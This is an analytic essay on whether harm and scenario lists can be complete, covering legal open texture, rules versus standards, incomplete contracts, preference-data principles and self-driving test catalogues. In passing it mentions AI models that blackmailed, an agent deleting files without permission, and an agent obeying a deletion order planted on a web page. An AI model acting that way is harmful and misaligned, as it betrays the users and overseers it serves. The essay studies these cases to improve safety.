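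A gap in a list doesn't always make the model fail. For example, blackmail dropped after Anthropic's training on advice. Gaps matter more for safety classifiers, as the scores for weapons and drugs show, and classifiers that work from a written policy need someone to add the rule first. Developers can fill gaps sooner by reviewing their lists whenever a model gains a tool, a memory or a new group of users, instead of waiting for an incident.

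## Unforeseen cases under legal rules and contracts

Like legislators and people who sign contracts, people who write harm lists must write for cases that haven't happened yet. Legal philosophers and economists have argued for decades about what a written text can settle in advance. Some of their arguments count against the possibility of a complete list of cases, and others suggest ways to manage without one.

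### Open texture, vagueness and ambiguity

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 essay *Verifiability*. He argued that most terms for things in the world have no definition that settles every possible case. Suppose someone finds a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but gives off a new kind of radiation. Our use of the word "gold" doesn't settle whether the substance is gold, because nobody has ever had to decide.

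Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A word such as "pink" or "heap" is vague because people hesitate over existing cases. If a town council bans "large vehicles" from a park, people will be unsure from the first day whether the ban covers some vans. The council can remove that doubt by banning vehicles longer than five meters instead.

Ambiguity is different again, because an ambiguous word has separate meanings. In a school rule against bringing bats into the hall, "bats" could mean animals or sports equipment, and the context usually shows which.

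Open texture remains after the council has dealt with both. The five-meter rule is precise, but it doesn't settle what to do about a six-meter robot that walks on legs and carries passengers. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, and held that more exact rules can remove vagueness but not open texture.

His argument shows that a doubtful case is always possible, but not that such cases are common. Nobody has found the radiating gold, and jewelers manage well with the ordinary definition. Open texture alone therefore doesn't refute closure, which allows rare omissions.

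### No vehicles in the park

In a 1958 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why legislators can't get rid of the penumbra, the unclear cases at the edge of a rule. They don't know every combination of facts that the future will bring, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. A council that bans cars to keep a park quiet may never have thought about a child's electric toy car, and so may not have decided whether some quiet should give way to the child's pleasure. When a toy car arrives, someone has to choose, and Hart called the judge's freedom to do so discretion.

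Hart also described a world in which legislators could provide for every case in advance. It would have a finite number of features, and people would know all of them and every way they could combine. This is close to what fewness and closure together require, and Hart thought our world was plainly not like that. But he also thought that settled rules guide most of life without fresh judgment, so he saw the penumbra as only a small part of the law.

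### The truck on the pedestal

Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in the same year, doubted that a word's meaning settles even the core cases. In his example, some residents want to mount a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as any car, but few people would think the rule forbids the memorial, because the council's reasons for the rule have nothing to do with monuments.

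Fuller gave another example, a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man has dozed off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but hasn't fallen asleep yet. A judge who applied the word "sleep" literally would fine the first man and release the second, while a judge who followed the rule's apparent purpose would do the reverse.

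Both examples count against sorting cases by the words that describe them, even where the words clearly apply. The rule is still useful, since someone who wants to drive through the park knows that the rule forbids it. Fuller's remedy also has a drawback, because judges who follow a rule's purpose have to identify it. A rule against vehicles might be meant to protect quiet, safety, clean air or the grass, and these purposes could lead to different answers about an electric scooter.

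Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Model of Rules* (1967) that judges in hard cases have less freedom than Hart supposed, because principles bind them where rules run out. A rule either applies or doesn't, while principles have weight and judges must balance them against each other. His main example was the 1889 New York case *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

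If Dworkin is right, an unforeseen case can have a correct answer that a judge could find by weighing familiar considerations. That would support the idea that training on a few kinds of situation can be enough, since those considerations could still decide cases the rules left out. But Dworkin called principles numberless, and said that they change so fast that a list would be out of date before its author was halfway through. Like moral particularists, he therefore denied that a complete list is possible, although he believed in principles and they don't.

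### When detail is worth writing in advance

Legislators also leave cases open because writing detailed laws takes effort. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers set before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court sets afterwards. "Drive no faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard. In Kaplow's analysis, a rule takes more effort to write because someone has to work out the right answer first, while a standard takes more effort to apply because drivers, police and courts have to work it out each time.

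A detailed rule is therefore worth writing for a type of case that recurs often. Suppose working out a rule for one type of case costs $10,000, and deciding a case costs $2 under the rule and $12 under the standard. The rule saves $10 a case, so it pays for itself after 1,000 cases. For a type that arises only 50 times, the total would be $10,100 under a rule and $600 under the standard.

Detailed rules can leave out a large share of cases. In a hypothetical set of a million types of case, the most common arises 100,000 times a year, the second half as often, the third a third as often, and so on. Only the first 100 types arise at least 1,000 times a year, and together they make up about 36% of all cases. If a rule needs 1,000 cases to recover the cost of writing it, a legislature that wanted to recover that cost within a year would leave the other 64% to a standard, even if it could foresee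 them all.

Developers of AI systems make the same choice when they decide which kinds of situation deserve their own instructions and examples. Even a type that arises once in ten years can justify a detailed rule if a mistake would be catastrophic, as with a failure at a nuclear plant. A standard saves money only if whoever applies it has good judgment, which a model also needs for uptake.

Standards can also turn into rules over time. Once a court has decided that 70 miles per hour is excessive on a certain road in the rain, later drivers and judges can rely on that decision.

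### Twenty-six factors for trade secrets

Lawyers often decide a new case by comparing it with old ones, and some researchers have tried to list the features that lawyers compare. In the 1990s, Vincent Aleven and Kevin Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh built CATO, a program that taught law students to argue from precedents in trade secret cases, where one company accuses another of taking confidential information. CATO described about 150 cases using 26 factors, 13 favoring the company that claimed the secret and 13 favoring the accused. For example, the claimant's side was stronger if the company had taken security measures and weaker if it had revealed the information in negotiations.

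A student argues a new case by finding a precedent that shares factors with it and was decided for the student's side. The opponent then points to factors that the two cases don't share. Later theorists, including John Horty, worked out when a precedent settles a new case. If the owner won the earlier case, the owner must also win any new case that has every factor that favored the owner in the earlier one and no additional factors that favor the accused.

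Suppose the owner of a trade secret won a case in which it had taken security measures and the accused's product was identical, although the owner had revealed the information in negotiations. In a new case with the same three factors, the accused has also bribed an employee. The bribe makes the owner's case stronger, so the owner must win. If the owner had also told outsiders the secret, the precedent would not settle the new case, and a judge would have to weigh the extra factor.

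The 26 factors can combine in 2²⁶, or about 67 million, ways. The precedent in this example settles for the owner every combination that includes its two factors for the owner, with or without the owner's other 11, and either its one factor for the accused or none. That is 2¹¹ × 2 = 4,096 combinations, so even 150 such precedents would settle less than 1% of the total. However, a precedent in which the owner won with one factor in its favor and five against would settle 2¹² × 2⁵ = 131,072 combinations. Precedents in which a side wins against strong opposition are therefore the most informative, much as training examples near a decision boundary are more informative than obvious ones.

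CATO is good evidence that a few features can describe a field of law. A later program by Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley grouped the factors by legal issue and correctly predicted the outcomes of about nine in ten of roughly 180 trade-secret cases. But trade secrecy is a narrow field, and people had coded the factors by reading judges' opinions. Judges write opinions to justify their decisions, so they tend to mention the facts that support them. This makes the outcome easier to predict from an opinion than it would be before the decision.

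If a program's list of factors leaves out a fact, the program treats the case as if that fact were absent and may confidently apply a precedent that a lawyer would reject. In 1970, a US appeals court decided a case about photographers who had flown over a half-built DuPont chemical plant in Texas and taken pictures that could reveal a secret process. The photographers argued that they hadn't trespassed, broken any aviation rule or betrayed anyone's confidence, but the court held that they had used improper means.

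A list of only trespass, bribery and broken promises would not have covered this case. The court could classify it because it asked more generally whether the photographers had obtained the information improperly. CATO also linked its factors to broader issues of this kind. Such an issue can show which side a new factor favors, but no precedent yet shows how much weight the new factor has against the others.

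### Contracts about things nobody can describe

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, proved that, under certain conditions, parties who can't describe future events can contract as well as if they could, provided that they can forecast their possible payoffs and how likely each is. The parties write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later. The result challenged the assumption of many economists that people must describe future events to provide for them. Those economists had used the difficulty of foreseeing events to explain why firms buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them.

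Suppose a clinic will need a new device next year, but neither the clinic nor the manufacturer can describe it yet. They know that it will cost the manufacturer 60 to make, that it is equally likely to be worth 100 or 200 to the clinic, and that any other device will be worthless. The manufacturer can spend 30 on research now to make the value of 200 certain. The research would raise the expected value by 50, so it is worth doing.

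If they sign nothing and split the gain equally next year, the manufacturer gets 20 if the gain is 40 and 70 if it is 140. Research would raise its expected share from 45 to 70, but that increase of 25 is less than the 30 the research costs, so the manufacturer doesn't do it.

If the parties could describe the two devices, they could set a price of 90 for the first and 170 for the second. Research would then raise the manufacturer's expected revenue by 40, and the manufacturer would go ahead with it. Since the parties can't describe the devices, they can agree on a price of 90 if the device is worth 100 and 170 if it is worth 200.

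Both sides will know the value next year, but a court won't, so the clinic could claim that a device worth 200 is worth only 100. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, explains how a contract can prevent this. In a simplified version of his contract, the manufacturer may challenge the clinic's claim. The clinic then pays the manufacturer a fine of 500 and chooses between buying the device for 150 and going without it.

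- If the clinic lied, the device is worth 200 to it, so it buys and reveals the lie. It ends up with 200 − 150 − 500 = −450, compared with the 30 it would have had by telling the truth.
- If the clinic told the truth, the device is worth 100 to it, so it declines. The manufacturer then pays 1,000 to an outsider for a false challenge and ends up with −500.

The clinic therefore tells the truth and the manufacturer never challenges it. The clinic pays the same price as it would under a contract that described both devices, and the manufacturer does the research. Maskin assumes that a court can tell at delivery whether the device is the right one.

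### Renegotiation and complexity

The fines work only if the two sides can't change the contract later. Suppose the clinic lies, the manufacturer challenges it, and the clinic declines the device anyway. The manufacturer now owes an outsider 1,000, and both sides would rather share that money. If they split it equally, the clinic gets its fine of 500 back. They can then bargain over the device, which yields a gain of 140, and take 70 each. The clinic ends up with 70 instead of the 30 it would get by telling the truth, so it lies.

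The manufacturer now gets 30 when the device is worth 100 and 70 when it is worth 200. Research would raise its expected return by only 20 but costs 30, so the manufacturer no longer does it.

The economists Ilya Segal, in *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999), and Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), made this kind of objection precise and added complexity by allowing a great many possible goods. In Hart and Moore's model, a contract becomes worthless as the number of possible goods grows, if the two sides can't commit not to renegotiate. Suppose the contract lets the seller choose what to deliver. The seller can threaten to deliver the cheapest useless item unless the buyer offers better terms. With enough items to choose from, there is always a very cheap one, whether or not the seller has invested in making the right item cheaper. The seller's bargaining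 position then barely depends on the investment, so the seller doesn't invest.

This result holds even if the parties can describe every good in advance. If they can commit not to renegotiate, they achieve the best outcome without describing any of the goods. The dispute is therefore mostly about commitment, and it does not refute Maskin and Tirole's claim that the lack of a description does no harm in itself.

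Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could register their contract publicly and have an arbitrator enforce it. They could also add a clause that lets either side collect a large penalty by revealing a second contract. Maskin's other reply relies on people's dislike of risk. A manufacturer whose challenge fails tosses a coin with the clinic instead of paying an outsider, and either pays the clinic a huge sum or receives the same sum from it. The clinic gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. A manufacturer that dislikes risk will still avoid making a false challenge.

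Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is common in practice, and few real contracts contain anything like these fines. Tirole's (1999) survey of the field discusses a tension between assuming that people are rational and assuming that they find contracts costly to write. The theorem is best read as a challenge to one explanation of incomplete contracts, not as advice to people who draft them.

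### Sorting cases by what is at stake

Maskin and Tirole's proof relies on treating two future states as equivalent if the options in one can be paired with the options in the other so that both parties have the same preferences over the paired options. A contract that gives the parties the same payoffs in equivalent states can be written without describing either state. For example, an uninvented machine and an undiscovered drug belong to the same kind if they are worth the same and cost the same.

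This suggests that developers could sort situations by what is at stake. An AI agent that meets a type of account, tool or document that didn't exist during its training can still ask who could lose something, how much, whether anyone could undo the loss, and whether the person affected agreed to the risk. If the answers determine the right response, a long list of new situations may include few new kinds of situation. Some additions to harm lists fit this pattern. For example, an agent that deletes files without permission causes a familiar loss in a new way.

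But sorting by stakes can also merge cases that need different treatment. Maskin and Tirole give an example in which an employee chooses to work or shirk, and the contract then selects one of two actions. The table shows the payoffs after subtracting the cost of the employee's effort.

| Employee's choice | Action | Employer's payoff | Employee's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | A | 3 | 1 |
| Works | B | 5 | 4 |
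| Shirks | A′ | 0 | 2 |
| Shirks | B′ | 2 | 5 |

If the parties can describe the actions in advance, they can agree on B after work and A′ after shirking. The employee then gets 4 for working and 2 for shirking, so the employee works. But the two states are equivalent, because each party's preference between A and B has the same direction and size as its preference between A′ and B′. A contract that can refer only to payoffs must therefore select B′ after shirking if it selects B after work. The employee then gets 5 for shirking and 4 for working, so the employee shirks.

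The states differ only in what happened earlier, which no longer affects anyone's preferences. Jong and Stone's merged rooms failed for a similar reason. The source of an instruction can matter in the same way, as when an agent receives the same order to delete records from an administrator and from a web page. A list of stakes would have to include authority and past conduct as well as gains and losses.

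The theorem also assumes that people can forecast their payoffs, which Maskin concedes may be too much to expect. H. L. A. Hart's point about the toy car raises a further difficulty. The clinic knows what a working device is worth to it, but the council hasn't decided how much quiet it would give up for a child's pleasure, so an agent can identify both stakes correctly and still lack an answer.

### How often written principles settle the choice

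Developers now use written principles to train AI models, and researchers have measured how often those principles leave the answer open. Much of this training relies on people or models choosing the better of two responses to a prompt. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined two public collections of such comparisons, one from Anthropic on harmlessness and one from Peking University on safety.

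They took 21 principles from an earlier project that asked the public how a chatbot should behave. For each pair of responses, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which response each principle favored, if either. The results fall into cases of consensus, where at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other; conflict, where two principles favor different responses; and indifference, where no principle favors either. The judge has to choose between the responses in cases of conflict or indifference, because the principles don't settle the choice.

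Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, and the rest showed either consensus or indifference. The researchers point out that adding principles reduces indifference but is likely to create more conflict, while making principles more specific reduces conflict but is likely to create more indifference. A developer therefore can't expect to remove both conflict and indifference by editing the list.

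People often chose the response that the principles opposed, as they did in 28.9% of consensus cases in the Anthropic collection. Even if every pair without a conflict had been a consensus case, the principles would have settled the choice the way people did in at most about 60% of pairs (0.85 × 0.711).

The disagreement that Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary has other possible explanations. Anthropic had largely let the people making the choices rely on their own ideas of what was helpful or harmless, so they weren't trying to apply these 21 principles and may have followed considerations missing from the list. GPT-4o may also have misread some principles, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a response is cruel itself takes discretion.

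They also ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in a conflict, then compared people's rankings with those of models. The table shows some results for the Anthropic collection. Its last column gives the percentage of pairs of principles that a judge ranked in the opposite order to people.

| Judge | Went against consensus | Ranked in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 0% |
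| Llama 3 8B, trained to predict people's choices | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B chat model, before further training | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| The same chat model, after training on predicted choices | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 35.1% |

GPT-4o's low figure in the second column is almost inevitable, because GPT-4o also judged what each principle favored. The model trained to predict people's choices learned something close to their priorities, but using its predictions to train a chat model didn't bring the chat model's priorities any closer to people's. However, the chat model went against consensus 66% of the time, and choosing at random would do so only half the time, which suggests that it handled the comparison task badly. Its answers to that task may be poor evidence of how it would respond to users.

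When people chose between conflicting principles, no principle prevailed every time. They gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to being helpful or protecting free speech. That order makes sense for a collection about harmlessness, but a collection about medical advice might produce a different one. The weights that Dworkin thought judges must find may therefore vary with the kind of situation, and if they do, one ranking of principles wouldn't be enough.

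### The judgment between a principle and a case

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) builds on these results to argue that alignment always involves interpretation. It draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of how people understand texts. In that tradition, part of what a principle requires becomes clear only in relation to a case, so a reader doesn't fix its meaning first and then apply it mechanically. A written list of principles leaves open which facts matter, how broadly to read each principle and which should prevail when they conflict. Someone has to settle these points, and a label that records only the better response doesn't show how they did it.

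This is a good argument against relying on the text of a list alone, and it agrees with Hart and Fuller. It is weaker against the claim that situations reduce to a few kinds, because interpretation can follow a regular pattern that a model could learn from examples, as judges' decisions on trade secrets seem to. The conflicts that Buyl and colleagues counted show that the principles leave a choice open, but people may still make that choice predictably. The model that learned to predict people's choices is some evidence that they do.

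Razeghi also concludes that asking a model to compare two prepared responses leaves out part of how it applies its principles. Faced with an unclear request, a model may ask a question, give a tentative answer or refuse, and the comparison doesn't measure these choices. If a loss between 0 and 1 measures how bad each response is, the average loss on the prepared responses can differ from the average on the model's own by at most the total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of responses under the two sources. If the model asks a clarifying question 30% of the time and only 2% of the prepared responses do, the distance is at least 0.28, so the bound can't rule out a test error of 28 percentage points.

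Recording people's reasons would remove some of the uncertainty. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user types a sentence with two nonsense words. Both responses ask for clarification, and the person comparing them prefers the longer one, writing that it was more considerate and that the other seemed dismissive. The choice alone also fits a principle in favor of detail, so a reader without the written reasons might infer that instead. This is the "grue" problem again.

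Bell and colleagues drew up a list of principles from such reasons and added others from a survey of what people want from AI in general. Participants preferred this list to one inferred from choices alone, though models trained on the two lists scored about the same on standard benchmarks. The survey was necessary because everyday comparisons rarely involve serious danger. People explaining why they preferred one answer to another wrote mostly about directness and correctness, so a list drawn only from their reasons would give too little weight to the principles that matter in rare, harmful cases.

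## Scenario catalogues for automated driving

Like people who write laws and contracts, engineers who test self-driving cars have to prepare for situations they can't describe in advance. They have gone further than most toward listing them. They have built catalogues of traffic situations, measured how much of real driving the catalogues cover, and argued that a finite catalogue can be enough. Robotaxis now carry passengers without a driver in several US cities, so their failures can be used to test that argument.

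### Why engineers stopped counting miles

The simplest way to show that an automated car is safe is to drive it until its crash rate is clear. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the US figure. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to cover 300 million miles without a death before their maker could be 95% confident that their rate is lower. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take almost 14 years to drive that far.

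Showing a moderate improvement takes far longer. If automated cars cause 20% fewer deaths, there should be about 80 deaths in 10 billion miles instead of 100. Chance alone often moves a count of 100 by 10 in either direction, so even that distance gives only a fairly clear answer. The same hundred cars would need more than 450 years to drive that far.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, estimated that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. It concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) cites similar estimates of 11 billion miles for the US and 6.6 billion kilometers for an automated motorway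 system in Germany.

Fleets have grown since then. If 3,800 robotaxis each drive 100 miles a day, they cover 300 million miles in a little over two years. But the public shares the road with them for all of those miles, and the company changes the software during that time, so the miles don't all come from the same version.

Scenario-based testing leaves out the long stretches of a motorway trip that pass without any event that could test the car. Engineers describe short sequences of traffic events, typically about ten seconds long according to Riedmaier and colleagues, and run the car through them in simulation or on a test track. They can also leave out easy cases, such as a faster car that pulls in far ahead.

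Regulators test simpler driver-assistance systems with a few fixed trials. Riedmaier and colleagues argue that this won't work for self-driving cars, because nobody can define what the car should do in every conceivable situation, and because manufacturers would tune their cars to a small published set of tests. Anthropic had a similar problem when it trained on scenarios that resembled its test, which improved the test score but not conduct elsewhere.

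### One cut-in at three levels

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, and a concrete scenario gives each quantity an exact value. The table uses invented ranges for a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead.

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves in ahead of the automated car |
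| Logical | The automated car drives at 80 to 130 km/h, the other car is 0 to 40 km/h slower, and the gap between them is 10 to 60 m |
| Concrete | The automated car drives at 120 km/h, the other at 90 km/h, and the gap is 20 m |

In steps of 1 km/h and 1 m, the logical scenario contains 51 × 41 × 51 = 106,641 concrete ones. They don't call for 106,641 different lessons, because a short formula sorts them. If the other car holds its speed, the automated car can avoid a collision by braking alone when the gap is at least

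v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the difference in speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is how hard the car can brake. With a delay of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², the concrete case in the table needs a gap of 8.5 m, so its 20 m is plenty. At a difference of 40 km/h the car needs 13.3 m, so a gap of 10 m makes a collision unavoidable unless somebody steers away or speeds up. The automated car's own speed drops out of the calculation.

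If a wet road halves the braking, a speed difference of 40 km/h needs a gap of 21 m, so a cut-in at 20 m is manageable on a dry road but not on a wet one. The formula handles this interaction between speed difference, gap and weather because the weather enters through the braking term.

The formula covers only the quantities that somebody thought to include. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a logical scenario never fully captures the functional scenario it is based on, because nobody can list every relevant quantity. For example, the car that cuts in might be towing a trailer that starts to sway.

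To avoid such omissions, engineers sort the elements of a scenario into layers: the road itself, fixed equipment such as signs, temporary changes such as road works, moving objects, and the environment, including weather. Some add a layer for digital information. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviewed about 150 papers on scenario generation and found that most concentrated on moving objects and that temporary changes received the least coverage on average.

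Catalogues grow quickly once these elements combine. In *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Birkemeyer and Schaefer modeled the motorway scenarios relevant to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the traffic ahead. Their model's 197 features combine into 152 trillion concrete scenarios. They tested sets of 7 scenarios, enough to include every feature, and sets of 80, enough to include every pair of features. They then planted one error in each of 62 copies of the software and counted how many faulty copies each set exposed.

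The sets that covered every pair exposed more errors than those that covered only single features, which fits the evidence from software that failures often require a combination of a few conditions. Random sets of the same size typically did about as well, but their results varied more between runs. These results come from one driving function with artificial errors, so they are only modest support for testing whole cars this way.

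For the experiment, the researchers had divided each continuous quantity, such as speed or rainfall, into three classes, assuming that every value in a class would trigger the same behavior. Picking exact values at random from the full range worked better than using these classes in the small sets and about equally well in the large ones. Birkemeyer and Schaefer conclude from earlier work that classes drawn up by experts are not sufficient. The cut-in formula suggests why, since a class of gaps from 10 to 30 m would contain both collisions and easy stops.

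### Known and unknown hazards

A car can cause a crash when none of its parts is broken. Zhang and colleagues give the example of glare that stops a camera from detecting the vehicle ahead. The car's software usually recovers by tracking where that vehicle was a moment earlier. If it doesn't, the car may brake too late and, when following closely on a motorway, injure someone.

ISO 21448, the international standard known as SOTIF (*Safety of the Intended Functionality*), deals with hazards of this sort. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead the car to behave dangerously.

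| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The developer has tested the scenario, and the car handles it | The car would handle it, but nobody has checked |
| Hazardous | The developer knows that the car behaves dangerously | The car would behave dangerously, and nobody knows |

Developers try to make the unknown hazardous area as small as possible, mainly by finding the scenarios in it and then fixing the hazards. They find these scenarios by recording real traffic, combining familiar elements in new ways, or using a program to search a logical scenario for the values that bring the car closest to a crash. They can then change the software, add a sensor, or narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker intends the car to drive.

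A general improvement can also shrink the area without anyone finding a particular scenario. Better brakes help in cut-ins that nobody has imagined, just as Anthropic's training on advice reduced blackmail. But a software change can create a hazard in a scenario that the car used to handle, so developers have to rerun the old tests.

Nobody can measure the unknown hazardous area directly. According to Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, the standard suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk but provides no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. Each manufacturer also has its own database, so a scenario known to one may not be known to another.

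The same review found that no automated method covered everything a car would probably meet on real roads. The missing elements included gravel, yellow lane markings, snow, motorbikes and a traffic light with a broken bulb. The reviewers noticed these gaps because they already knew about such things, so their check could prove a catalogue incomplete but not complete.

*Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), from DGITM at the French transport ministry, summarizes the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving. The regulation names specific tests, such as lane changes and a pedestrian crossing the road, and kinds of things the car must detect and respond to, including road works, emergency vehicles, rain and snow. Manufacturers must also generate scenarios to cover other "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations. DGITM advises them to include every generated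 scenario in the risk analysis, even if they then label it implausible, so that they don't drop any without a reason.

One proposal defines "reasonably foreseeable" statistically. The review *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Nakamura and colleagues that counts a value as foreseeable if it lies within a range that captures 99% of the distribution. The method assumes that the quantities describing a scenario vary independently, which is doubtful because drivers tend to leave smaller gaps at low speeds. Even if a scenario had ten independent quantities and engineers cut each at its own 99% range, nearly 10% of cases would have at least one value outside.

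### The argument for a finite catalogue

Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, give an explicit argument that a finite catalogue can be complete. They use the term "scenario concept" for a set of scenario categories with their definitions and relations, and call it complete for a given use if it adequately captures all the relevant driving situations. They break this claim into smaller ones, state the opposite of each, and look for evidence that the opposite is true. For the movements of road users, the argument has roughly these premises:

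1. Description. Six layers are enough to describe every element of a scenario.
2. Cutting. Engineers can divide any drive into stretches of road, intersections and roundabouts, each lasting from the moment the car enters until it leaves.
3. Elements. The relation between the car and any one other road user always belongs to one of a limited set of base scenarios, such as following a vehicle. Combining a few mutually exclusive properties generates the whole set.
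4. Combination. Situations with several road users are combinations of base scenarios.
5. Relevance. The car's behavior depends only on what these descriptions include.
6. Evidence. Recorded traffic contains nothing that the base scenarios fail to describe.

Work by Neurohr and colleagues (2021) on criticality analysis supports the description premise. Glasmacher and colleagues report that the team built an ontology, a structured inventory of concepts and their relations, to explore what could influence a scenario, and arranged the factors in the six layers. The inventory makes omissions easier to spot because people can check one layer at a time, but it contains only factors that somebody has thought of or observed.

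The premise about evidence relies on saturation, the point at which a discovery curve flattens. Hartjen and colleagues (2020) looked for saturation in recorded driving. According to the 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues, Hartjen's group compared the distribution of maneuvers in all their data with the distribution in part of it, and counted the distinct sequences of maneuvers. Nobody knows the level at which that count would settle, so it can't be expressed as a percentage of the total.

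Glasmacher and colleagues tested their own categories on inD, a set of 13,499 paths that drones recorded at four urban intersections in Germany. Their rules detected 59,253 base scenarios, with at least one in every second of the recordings. They required each category to be defined by what it contains, because a category for "everything that isn't a vehicle" would have made the test impossible to fail. The number of different base scenarios leveled off as they added data, and so did the range of starting speeds within them.

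This is good evidence that the categories describe those four intersections. Glasmacher and colleagues acknowledge that the data are far from complete for any realistic use, and that the argument can stop holding when new types of road user or road layout appear. De Gelder and colleagues point out that the definition of completeness leaves "adequately" undefined.

The premise about relevance is the weakest. For their example, Glasmacher and colleagues assumed a car that responds only to the movements of others, and they left perception out. A school bus standing at the curb with its red lights flashing has the same path as an empty parked bus, so a description of movements puts both in one category, although the car must stop for the first and may pass the second. The lights would have to be described in another layer, and the researchers leave the detailed argument for the other layers to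 future work.

The combination premise keeps the catalogue finite but not short. With 20 base scenarios and four other road users nearby, there are 8,855 combinations, even if it doesn't matter which road user does what. Glasmacher and colleagues avoid part of this growth by replaying the surrounding traffic from recordings and adjusting it where the tested car behaves differently from the recorded one. A weakness of relying on recorded behavior, according to Riedmaier and colleagues, is that other drivers would have acted differently if the tested car had.

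### Coverage that reaches 100%

If a catalogue has fixed categories, engineers can compute how well a set of recordings covers them. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, did this with highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Following a vehicle at a steady speed was the most common category, with 102,308 cases. Cut-ins occurred 2,992 times, and merging between two vehicles was the rarest category, with 819 cases.

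Their first measure uses tags, which are features such as "truck", "at the side, in the left lane" or "accelerating". If N is the number of recorded scenarios in a category that have a given tag, and n is the number the engineers want, then

coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. With 18 tags and ten categories there are 180 pairings. The rarest was a lane change with a vehicle behind while another vehicle moved to the right, which occurred 12 times. Coverage was therefore 100% when the researchers asked for ten examples of each pairing. If they asked for 100, nine pairings would fall short and coverage would be about 97%.

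The second measure, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, was only about 75%. In the remaining quarter, either no other vehicle was nearby or none of those nearby was doing anything on the list. Adding one category, "no leading vehicle", would bring the figure to 100%.

Two more measures concern the other road users. All vehicles within 10 m ahead in the same lane took part in some scenario. Coverage fell below 100% farther ahead, because in a traffic jam the car in front of the leading car can be close without fitting any scenario category. Vehicles two lanes away never counted as the main participant, even though a driver can cross two lanes at once to reach an exit.

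De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can mean little. For example, two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would cover every moment of every trip. Software that wrongly detects scenarios also raises the score. Adding categories to cover more moments tends to lower the tag measure, because some new categories will be rare and few of their scenarios will have every tag.

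Any measure that can reach 100% has this limitation, because someone has to fix the full list before computing a percentage, and the result is relative to that list. Measures that try to account for what the list lacks can't reach 100% in practice. In the 2025 review, de Gelder and colleagues describe one from 2023 that estimates how much space the scenarios would fill with unlimited data. It assumes that the filled space grows along a particular curve as data is added, so the percentage depends on that assumption. Broadly similar estimates were too low on the larger programs in the fuzzing experiments.

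The score also depends on which roads were recorded. The highD recordings contain only cars and trucks on motorways, so a catalogue could cover them completely without including a pedestrian, a school bus or a flooded street. De Gelder and colleagues note that a car must deal safely with the conditions it meets, which may differ from those its makers designed it for, but they leave open how to measure the difference.

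The recordings help engineers turn test results into a crash rate, which they cannot do with the catalogue alone. In highD, cut-ins occurred about once every 13 km. If a car crashes in one of every million cut-ins, cut-ins alone would cause a collision about every 13 million km. Engineers can add up the crash rates for all the categories, but the total leaves out crashes from any category missing from the catalogue.

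### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs the best-documented robotaxi service in the US. Each of its failures could have happened because Waymo's preparation left out that kind of situation, or because the cars mishandled a kind it had included.

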